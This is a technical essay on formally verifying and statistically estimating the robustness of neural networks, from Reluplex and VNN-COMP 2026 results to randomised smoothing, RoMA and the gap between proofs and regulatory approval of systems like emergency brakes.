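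Without the two ReLU equations, this would be a set of linear constraints, which the simplex algorithm has solved efficiently in practice since the 1940s. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases. Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, postpones that choice for as long as possible. It might start from x = 0, p = 0.8 and q = 0.8, which gives y = 1.6 and satisfies all the linear constraints. But ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.8, so it adjusts the numbers. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated adjustments fail. Here y is at most 1 in both cases, so the constraints have no solution, which proves the property.

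Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The researchers wrote ten properties, one of which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. These properties cover whole regions of flight conditions, so an engineer learns more from them than from a statement about inputs close to one recorded encounter.

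The same group later checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query, and three tools solved all 186. The French tool PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries.

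The queries produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a set of flight conditions in which a network breaks its rule, and an engineer can replay it. The counterexamples show that the networks did not satisfy all the rules people had written for them. A quarter of the queries failed, but that does not mean a quarter of flights would be dangerous, since the properties differ in importance and the conditions in the counterexamples may be rare in flight.

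### Linear relaxation

Most leading verifiers now bound each neuron with straight lines instead of plain ranges. If the input h of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(h) is at most u(h − l)/(u − l), the line joining the two ends of its graph, and at least αh, for any slope α between 0 and 1. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation.

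In the two-neuron network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons. The upper lines are (1 + x)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second, which sum to exactly 1 because the x terms cancel. Interval bounds failed to prove the property, but linear relaxation proves it without any splits because its lines bound both neurons in terms of their shared input.

These bounds still include impossible values. At x = 0, the relaxation allows y to be as high as 1, although the true output is 0. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer until the final bounds are too wide to prove anything. The verifier can then adjust the slopes α to tighten the bounds, or split the input ranges of some neurons and recompute the bounds for each part.

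α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, does both. It tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains neural networks, and feeds the result of each split back into the bounds. The calculation consists mainly of operations on large matrices, so it runs well on graphics processors. This speed is a large part of why verifiers can now handle networks far beyond ACAS Xu.

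### Lipschitz bounds

A third approach uses a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L times d. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) applies this to the gap between the scores of two labels. Suppose an image classifier gives "3" a score of 7 and "8" a score of 4, and this gap can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance. Then no change smaller than 1.5 units can make "8" overtake "3". If no other label can overtake "3" within that distance either, the answer is robust to any change smaller than 1.5 units.

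To obtain L, the verifier calculates how much each layer's matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs, then multiplies the results. ReLU never increases a difference, so it does not raise the product. In the two-neuron network, each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of √2, so L is 2. Since y is 0 at x = 0, this bound allows y to reach 2 at a distance of 1. The true rate of change is only 1, and the bound is no better here than the one from intervals.

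The great advantage of this method is its speed in use. The long calculation happens once, after training, and each decision then needs only some subtractions and comparisons. A deployed system could check every answer this way and pass the uncertain ones to a person. The disadvantage is that the bound can be loose. If the calculation overestimates each of ten layers by a factor of 1.5, the final bound is about 58 times too large. Developers therefore train networks specifically to have small Lipschitz bounds, as Klas Leino and colleagues did in the work that Tobler and colleagues build on.

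### What verifiers could settle in 2026

VNN-COMP is the best place to test the common claim that proofs are only possible for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and an extended track added another 245. The time limits for the queries in a benchmark normally total at most six hours, so most queries get between a few seconds and several minutes. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

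α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 245 in the extended track. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
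| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

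The statement about a few thousand neurons is therefore out of date. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 13.5 million ReLU neurons, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe the competition's models as having a few hundred to a few million parameters, a range that excludes VGG-16. Their main comparison, with large language models, still holds because those can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

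The VGG-16 result is narrow because it covers only 18 queries, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. When only one pixel may vary, most of the network's neurons stay on the same side of zero, leaving few undecided neurons for the verifier to resolve. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet 77 of their 200 queries remained unsolved. Another benchmark uses networks rewritten into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons, to make the same property harder to prove.

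The overall figure of 94% also depends on which queries were included. Almost a third come from the tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest. But in several image benchmarks, the designers removed every query that a basic version of linear relaxation could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than a typical user's. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain tool that looks for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without splitting, solved 46%. Branch and bound accounts for much of the difference between the two tools.

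A verifier can solve a query by finding a counterexample, which shows that the property is false. For the traffic-sign networks, no tool proved any property, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, one such network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% it is also provably robust when every brightness value may change by up to two steps out of 255. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on only 6.6%, so it found counterexamples for most of the images that were labelled correctly but not proved robust. When the permitted change grows to eight steps, a network trained for that limit labels only 57.2% correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%. Faster verifiers cannot close this gap between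 accuracy and provable robustness, because most of the unproved properties are false.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than the image classifiers above. An ordinary layer multiplies its input only by fixed weights, so the result follows a straight line. A transformer's attention layers calculate how much each word should influence the others by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The product of two varying numbers forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a flat bound fits badly.

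Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product qk is then never more than q − k + 1. This bound is exact at q = −1, k = 1, where both sides equal −1, but loose at q = 1, k = −1, where the product is again −1 and the bound is 3. A second bound, k − q + 1, is loose at the first point and exact at the second. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) takes the smaller of the two bounds at each point. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so the combined bound can be written with a ReLU, which verifiers already handle well. On 1,400 robustness tasks with ten small sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, this gave tighter results than the previous best method for most tasks. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

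Text also makes it harder to define the set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every one. Researchers usually work with embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and let these numbers vary slightly. This gives a continuous region that bound propagation can handle, but most points in it do not correspond to any text.

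In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, from its embeddings to its output. They found no earlier end-to-end verification of a model that size. However, the permitted changes to the embeddings, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The certificates therefore do not cover a sentence with even one word changed.

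Their end-to-end results also rest partly on sampling, because carrying bounds through many layers requires the method to estimate one error term from samples, which it then multiplies by a safety factor of 2 for GPT-2. Attacks on 450 combinations of inputs and perturbation sizes found no counterexample, which is reassuring but not a proof. Zhang and colleagues do have a fully analytical method for the first attention layer, and they used it to compare two attention heads (units within the layer) that earlier researchers had put in the same category because both detect repeated words. Under small perturbations, the method proved that one head kept its focus on all 60 test sentences, but it could prove this for the other head on only one sentence.

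For a medium-sized GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks failed in 91% of cases, so up to half of them were neither certified nor refuted.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify parts of language models. Safety researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler network to imitate it and reading that network's features. Ladner and Althoff compute a proven limit on how far the layer and its imitation can diverge when the text changes slightly. They do this for individual layers of several models, including Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, but acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole model. They propose to prove each block separately and then show that each block's possible outputs fall within the inputs assumed for the next. For one GPT-2 layer,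 the input sets they can currently handle are about five times too small for this.

Another obstacle is that a model may not have the property to be proved. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. In those cases, even a perfect verifier could only report a counterexample.

Verifiers can already do more when a small network sits on top of a language model. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot, or whether a question is medical. The verifier examines only the small network, over a box containing many paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, though it refuted 61% of them. The hiring tool has a similar structure if it ranks applicants with a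 small network. Its provider could then prove properties of the ranking, but not that the general-purpose model reads every nursing registration correctly. For models of that size, providers have to rely on estimates from sampling, such as randomised smoothing.

### Errors in the verifier itself

Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers award 10 points for a right result and deduct 150 for a wrong one, so NeuralSAT scored nothing on the sentence classifiers despite 963 correct answers.

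False proofs are the hardest errors to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample, but when a tool reports a proof, the organisers usually learn that it is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score here. Researchers now try to expose such errors by building queries with known answers or by hiding counterexamples where standard attacks do not find them. α,β-CROWN's one error occurred on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

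Vibecheck, the runner-up, solved 3,108 queries without a recorded error. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The result shows how quickly people can now write a strong verifier, but it gives less reason to trust an individual proof, since the evidence that Vibecheck is sound comes from testing. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check.

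A logically valid proof may not hold for a running program if it assumes different arithmetic from the computer's. The Pennsylvania lecture gives the example of averaging two whole numbers by adding them and dividing by two. The method is mathematically correct, but with ordinary 32-bit integers, the sum of two billion and two billion is too large to store, and the average comes out at about minus 147 million. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they depend on the order of the calculations and can therefore differ between machines. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so if a network's top two scores are almost equal, a proof that one is always higher may not hold on the actual hardware.

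The competition changed its rules in 2026 for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

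Tobler and colleagues show how much damage such errors can do. They examined Leino and colleagues' Lipschitz certifier and found three flaws. The first was a bug in the calculation of the bounds. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely affects what the network does. The certifier then rated 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly and robustly labelled. The researchers found alterations within the stated limit that changed the label of 8,682 of the certified images. A dishonest supplier could have published this model with a certificate claiming high robustness.

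The second flaw caused the certifier to approve any answer in which all labels had equal scores, which is the least robust answer possible. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for inputs that produced such a tie. The third flaw came from floating-point rounding, which reduced the calculated Lipschitz bound to zero when the weights were very small, as if the output could never change. The original certifier also estimated its bounds with a method that does not guarantee an upper limit.

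Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the certifier approves an output, no input within the given distance can lead to a different label. Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove this for the code that actually runs. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot distort its bounds. Such proofs take about ten times as much work as ordinary programming, according to an estimate they cite. They chose Lipschitz bounds partly because the method is simple enough to make such a proof practical.

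The certifier works only for plain ReLU networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so it could not replace α,β-CROWN. Users also have to trust Dafny. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. Their specification describes a network that uses exact arithmetic, which few deployed networks use.

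## Estimating robustness when proof is out of reach

When a network is too large for a verifier, a provider can run it on many altered inputs to estimate how it behaves. People use "robustness guarantee" loosely, for claims of different strength. A worst-case guarantee, which is what a verifier proves, rules out failure on every input in a defined set. An average-case guarantee only limits the share of failures among inputs drawn at random from the set. Either kind holds only with a stated confidence if it rests on a random sample.

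ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network 2.7 shows how far the worst case and the average can differ. A verifier that checks one of the safety rules on this network stops at the first counterexample and reports that the rule does not hold. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) instead measures how much of the input region breaks the rule, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call quantitative verification, and finds that the share is at least 2.35%. A sampling method described below puts it at 2.79%. The network therefore satisfies the rule on about 97% of random inputs from that region, but has no worst-case guarantee.

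Even a far smaller share of failing inputs leaves some for an attacker to find. If only one in a million versions of the small colour picture in the last section fooled the network, the number that did would still have more than 1,400 digits. An attacker needs only one of these, even though random noise would seldom produce it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a worst-case guarantee with a stated confidence, but the guarantee applies to a new, smoothed classifier built from the provider's original. The original, called the base classifier, can be any network. To label a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every brightness value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the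 best possible guarantee for normally distributed noise, the usual kind. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the noise level and is measured on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", and someone then alters the picture. The noisy copies of the altered picture largely overlap with those of the original, so the share labelled "cat" can only fall gradually as the alteration grows. Cohen and colleagues calculated how fast it can fall. The fall is steepest when the base classifier has a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to the alteration. For 90% of the copies to land on the "cat" side, that boundary must lie 1.28 times the noise level, σ, from the original picture. An alteration of size d moves the picture d/σ noise levels towards the boundary, leaving a share of Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where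 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a noise level of 0.5, an alteration of 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to 75%, and one of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, at which point "cat" might lose the vote.

With two classes, the certified radius is therefore R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In this example, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With more classes, evaluators usually treat all the other labels as one and use the same formula.

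The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one brightness value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by five steps each. A picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 150,000 values at the usual resolution. An attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by less than half a step.

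Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies of the picture through the network to guess the winning label. They run 100,000 new copies, count how many receive that label, and calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. About 90,300 "cat" labels out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.90 and the radius of 0.64. The same proportion in 1,000 copies gives a bound of 0.87 and a radius of 0.56. The confidence level applies to each run separately, so a provider that certifies 10,000 pictures should allow for about ten false certificates, without knowing which they are.

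### What smoothing costs

Even if every copy receives the same label, a finite sample cannot establish a probability of 1. The radius therefore cannot exceed 3.2 times the noise level with 10,000 copies, or 3.8 times with 100,000. In practice, a larger radius requires more noise, which hides more of the image.

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures. Newer systems often pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise, and classify the cleaned copy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested such a system and built a version that chooses a noise level for each picture. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling. They construct networks of up to two billion parameters from layers that cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs, so the Lipschitz bound from the last section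 is 1 and a certificate follows from a single run. On ImageNet, the systems compare as follows:

| Classifier | Noise level | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57% | – | 37% | – |
| With diffusion model | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
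| With diffusion model | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per picture | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | none | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – |

"Certified" here means that the label is both correct and provably stable. The share at radius 1 has risen from 37% to 52% since 2019, but nearly half the pictures still lack a certificate for a change that most people would not notice. Choosing the noise for each picture helps less on ImageNet than Sun and colleagues' comparison with earlier adaptive methods suggests. A fixed noise level of 0.5 does slightly better at every radius they report up to 1.5, and does worse only at radius 2. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many pictures at radius 1 as Hu and colleagues' networks do, but any one certificate has a small chance of being false. Hu and colleagues' result also shows that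 size alone does not put proof out of reach, and that the difficulty lies with large networks that were not designed for it.

Certifying a picture takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for one ImageNet picture. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for a much smaller CIFAR-10 picture with standard smoothing, even with a modern graphics card and only 10,000 copies. Labelling a picture without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, although the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. A provider could certify a test set before release and use the faster method afterwards, but then no live input would have its own certificate.

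It would also have to deploy the smoothed classifier, since the certificate does not cover the original network. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, show that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier was trained without noise. They propose a shortcut that runs the network once, approximates its response to noise with a straight line and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but their confidence bound covers only the sampling from the fitted distribution, so drawing more samples will not reveal whether the straight line describes the network badly.

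### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA, the test that Levy and Perl propose for certificates, gives up the worst case and estimates an average. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for accidental disturbances such as a scratched lens or a faulty connection. It leaves the network unchanged and works on one picture at a time:

1. Make 1,000 altered copies, changing each brightness value at random by at most 0.04.
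2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, transform them and test again, and stop without a result if they fail a second time.
4. Calculate from their mean and standard deviation how often a score would exceed a threshold, here 60%.

In one example with 10,000 copies, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives Levy and Katz a robustness score of 95.91%, so roughly 4% of random alterations would make the network choose a wrong label with more than 60% confidence. They ignore less confident mistakes because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator about those. That may be reasonable in a cockpit, but a hiring tool without such a warning could overlook a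 nursing registration with 55% confidence, and the score would not count that mistake.

The Box-Cox transformation replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, using the λ that brings the results closest to a normal distribution. It is often needed, since only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced normally distributed scores without it. With it, RoMA returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another.

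A regulator can learn little about a whole system from the score for one picture, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates robustness for a whole category. The tool draws representative pictures from the category, keeps those that the network labels correctly, runs RoMA on each and averages the scores. It adds an error margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 pictures per category, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

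The error margin was five percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst categories. The researchers reported a chance below 0.16% that the average of 100 pictures is more than five points too high. To get that figure, they assumed that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean, and they estimated the standard deviation from the same sample. Without that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality for scores between 0 and 1 allows a chance of up to 61%, and they would have needed about 920 pictures per category for 99% confidence.

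The averages also leave out ordinary mistakes. This network mislabelled 6.3% of the unaltered test pictures, and gRoMA discards such pictures before it starts. A network with a robustness score of 99.5% can therefore fail much more often than 0.5% of the time.

### The comparison with exact counting

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checked RoMA against Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing the input region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the unsafe pieces gives the true failure rate.

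| Network | True failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Model 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 minutes | 7 minutes |
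| Five ACAS Xu networks | unknown | 0.82% to 2.79% | stopped at 24 hours | 10 to 15 minutes |

The agreement to within 1% that Levy and Perl describe for networks such as ACAS Xu comes from the six small synthetic networks. Exact Count did not finish on any ACAS Xu network, so there was no true value to compare with RoMA's estimates. The only outside check is the 2.35% minimum for network 2.7, which is consistent with RoMA's 2.79% but would be equally consistent with 10%.

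The six networks are also an easy test because they fail so often. Counting the failures on 10,000 random inputs would usually come within one percentage point too. An error of that size matters much more when failures are rare. If a system's true failure rate were 1.4%, an estimate one point too low would be 0.4%, and the system would appear to meet a 0.5% limit. The two largest errors in the table were both underestimates of about one point.

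### The braking system

Levy and Perl use an automatic emergency brake to show how the whole procedure would work for a product. The regulator and the developer first divide the limit of one failure in a billion hours among sensor noise, glare and lens scratches. Noise is always present, glare is common but brief, and scratches are rarer but more likely to cause an error.

Levy and Perl give no figures for the conditions, but suppose glare affects 5% of driving time and scratches affect 1%. The regulator could then allow a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour from noise, 4 × 10⁻⁹ during glare and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens. Weighted by exposure, these rates add up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁹.

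The developer next collects pictures in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. RoMA makes altered versions of each one, records the network's confidence in the runner-up label, checks whether these scores are normally distributed and estimates how often the network would fail to detect the pedestrian. gRoMA averages these estimates and adds its error margin. The brake passes only if this upper bound is at most 10⁻⁹. If it fails, the developer looks for the cause, perhaps glare from a particular angle, then retrains the network and repeats the test. On the road, a separate monitor checks for conditions outside the tested range, such as extreme weather, and triggers a fallback manoeuvre if it detects them.

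The test is still only a plan, and no brake could pass it with sample sizes like those tried so far, because the five-point margin in the gRoMA experiment is 50 million times the limit. The procedure also skips any pedestrian the network misses in the original picture, which is the failure a driver would worry about most. Braking for a pedestrian who is not there would need a separate test.

### Failures that the sample does not contain

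Levy and Katz fit a normal curve because they consider counting impractical when failures are very rare. But they must then rely on the curve where they have no data. The most extreme of 1,000 normally distributed scores usually lies a little over three standard deviations from the mean, while a score with a 10⁻⁹ probability of being exceeded lies six away. Passing a normality test shows only that the curve fits reasonably well within the range of the observed scores. The fit cannot be exact, because confidence scores lie between 0 and 1 and a normal curve has no limits.

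Suppose one alteration in 100,000 triggers a fault unrelated to the rest of the network's behaviour. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. RoMA could then report a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a narrow weakness could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

For less extreme limits on the failure rate, counting failures is often practical. If 100,000 altered inputs produce no failure, the rate is below 0.003% with 95% confidence, however the scores are distributed. Cohen and colleagues tested that many altered copies of one picture in under two minutes.

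The normality assumption holds even less well for language models. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, on judging whether film reviews were positive. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The robustness estimates were still good, at 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with 94.61% and 93.84% when the researchers tried every possible single-letter error. But these are failure rates of about 6%, which can be measured well by simply counting failures, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method estimates rare failures.

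If the scores cannot be made to fit a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest testing a neighbouring set of alterations, such as synonyms instead of typing errors, and marking the rest as uncertified. This makes the calculation possible, but the result does not measure robustness to typing errors, which applicants will still make in their CVs.

### Attackers, sunlight and random noise

RoMA excludes deliberate attacks by design, though these can have far larger effects than random changes. Suppose a network just adds up the 3,072 brightness values of a small picture. If each value changes at random by up to 0.04, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 1.3. An attacker who raises every value by 0.04 moves the total by 123, which is 96 times as far. No realistic number of random samples would come near that, so a RoMA score cannot support the cybersecurity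 part of Article 15. Randomised smoothing covers attacks within its radius, but an attacker who knows the system can still push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain.

The same calculation casts doubt on independent random noise as a model of accidents. Sunlight also raises many brightness values together, so it can accidentally have the same effect as the attack. A scratch affects a line of neighbouring pixels. RoMA accepts any distribution of alterations, but Levy and Katz changed each value independently in their experiments. Certifying a camera against glare requires simulating glare and showing that the simulation resembles real glare on the road.

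### Testing without the weights

Despite these weaknesses, sampling suits an outside examiner better than formal verification does. A verifier needs the network's weights, which commercial developers are often unwilling to hand over. A market surveillance authority or notified body can run a sampling test through the same interface as any customer. When the developer releases an update, the examiner can repeat the test and compare the result with the same limit. A test that counts failures needs only the system's answers. RoMA also needs confidence scores, which some products do not display, but asking for these is a much smaller request than asking for the weights.

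An authority could repeat the earlier test of the hiring tool on 598 CVs, but alter each one as real applicants might, with a different template, an abbreviation, a poor scan or a typing error. If the tool still found every registration, the authority would have established the 0.5% limit for that mix of alterations.

RoMA's curve is most useful when a comparison matters more than the exact rate. In Levy and Katz's main experiment, random alterations caused confident errors in 2.9% of cases for pictures of cats and 0.6% for pictures of trucks. A developer can act on a gap that wide, and a regulator can ask about it, even if neither trusts the exact rates.

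## What a proof leaves open in a regulated system

Suppose the maker of the emergency brake gets a proof in place of RoMA's estimates. It collects 10,000 pictures in which its network detects a pedestrian, and a verifier proves that changing each pixel value by up to two brightness steps would not alter any of those detections. But the authority that approves the car needs to know whether it stops for people on real roads. Cars have their own approval law, but a system under the AI Act would face the same gap between what is proved and what the authority needs to know. Closing that gap takes at least five further assumptions, none of which the proof supports.

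### From the network to the road

One assumption is that the specification captures what matters. The specification here covers 10,000 pictures and their near copies, so it leaves out a person pushing a bicycle if no picture shows one. It also sets no limit on false alarms, so a network that answered "pedestrian" to every input would satisfy it, even though the car could never move.

A better specification would cover the whole car, requiring it to stop before it reaches anyone standing in its path. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection. Positions and speeds are enough to define a collision, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a person.

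At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car travels 4.2 metres before braking and about 12 metres while braking, or 16.2 metres in all. An engineer can therefore prove that the car stops in time whenever the system detects a stationary person at least 17 metres ahead.

This theorem covers only the modelled conditions, which include a dry road, so it remains true even if the car hits someone on a wet one. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 23.5 metres to stop. If it detects someone 17 metres away, it hits them at about 29 km/h.

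The proof also assumes that the sensors report correctly. If the radar reads 17 metres when the distance is 15, the car stops 1.2 metres too late. Makers often add a second kind of sensor, but as with the duplicated aircraft pumps, they can multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time, each misses 5% of pedestrians in the rain, and both miss about one pedestrian in 40,000 overall.

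The other components have to work too. If an overloaded computer takes half a second longer to pass on the network's answer, the car travels another 6.9 metres before braking. Finally, people have to respond as expected. The driver behind must also stop, and the car's own driver must not start relying on the brake and looking at a phone. Habits can change after approval. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and then drive more aggressively around them.

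Their paper gives a simple rule for how such doubts weaken a guarantee. If the model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A brake that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so with an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is only 96.5%. Guaranteeing aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would require an ε below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A wrong model does not always cause a crash, so the car may do much better than this minimum, but the proof cannot show that it does.

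### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

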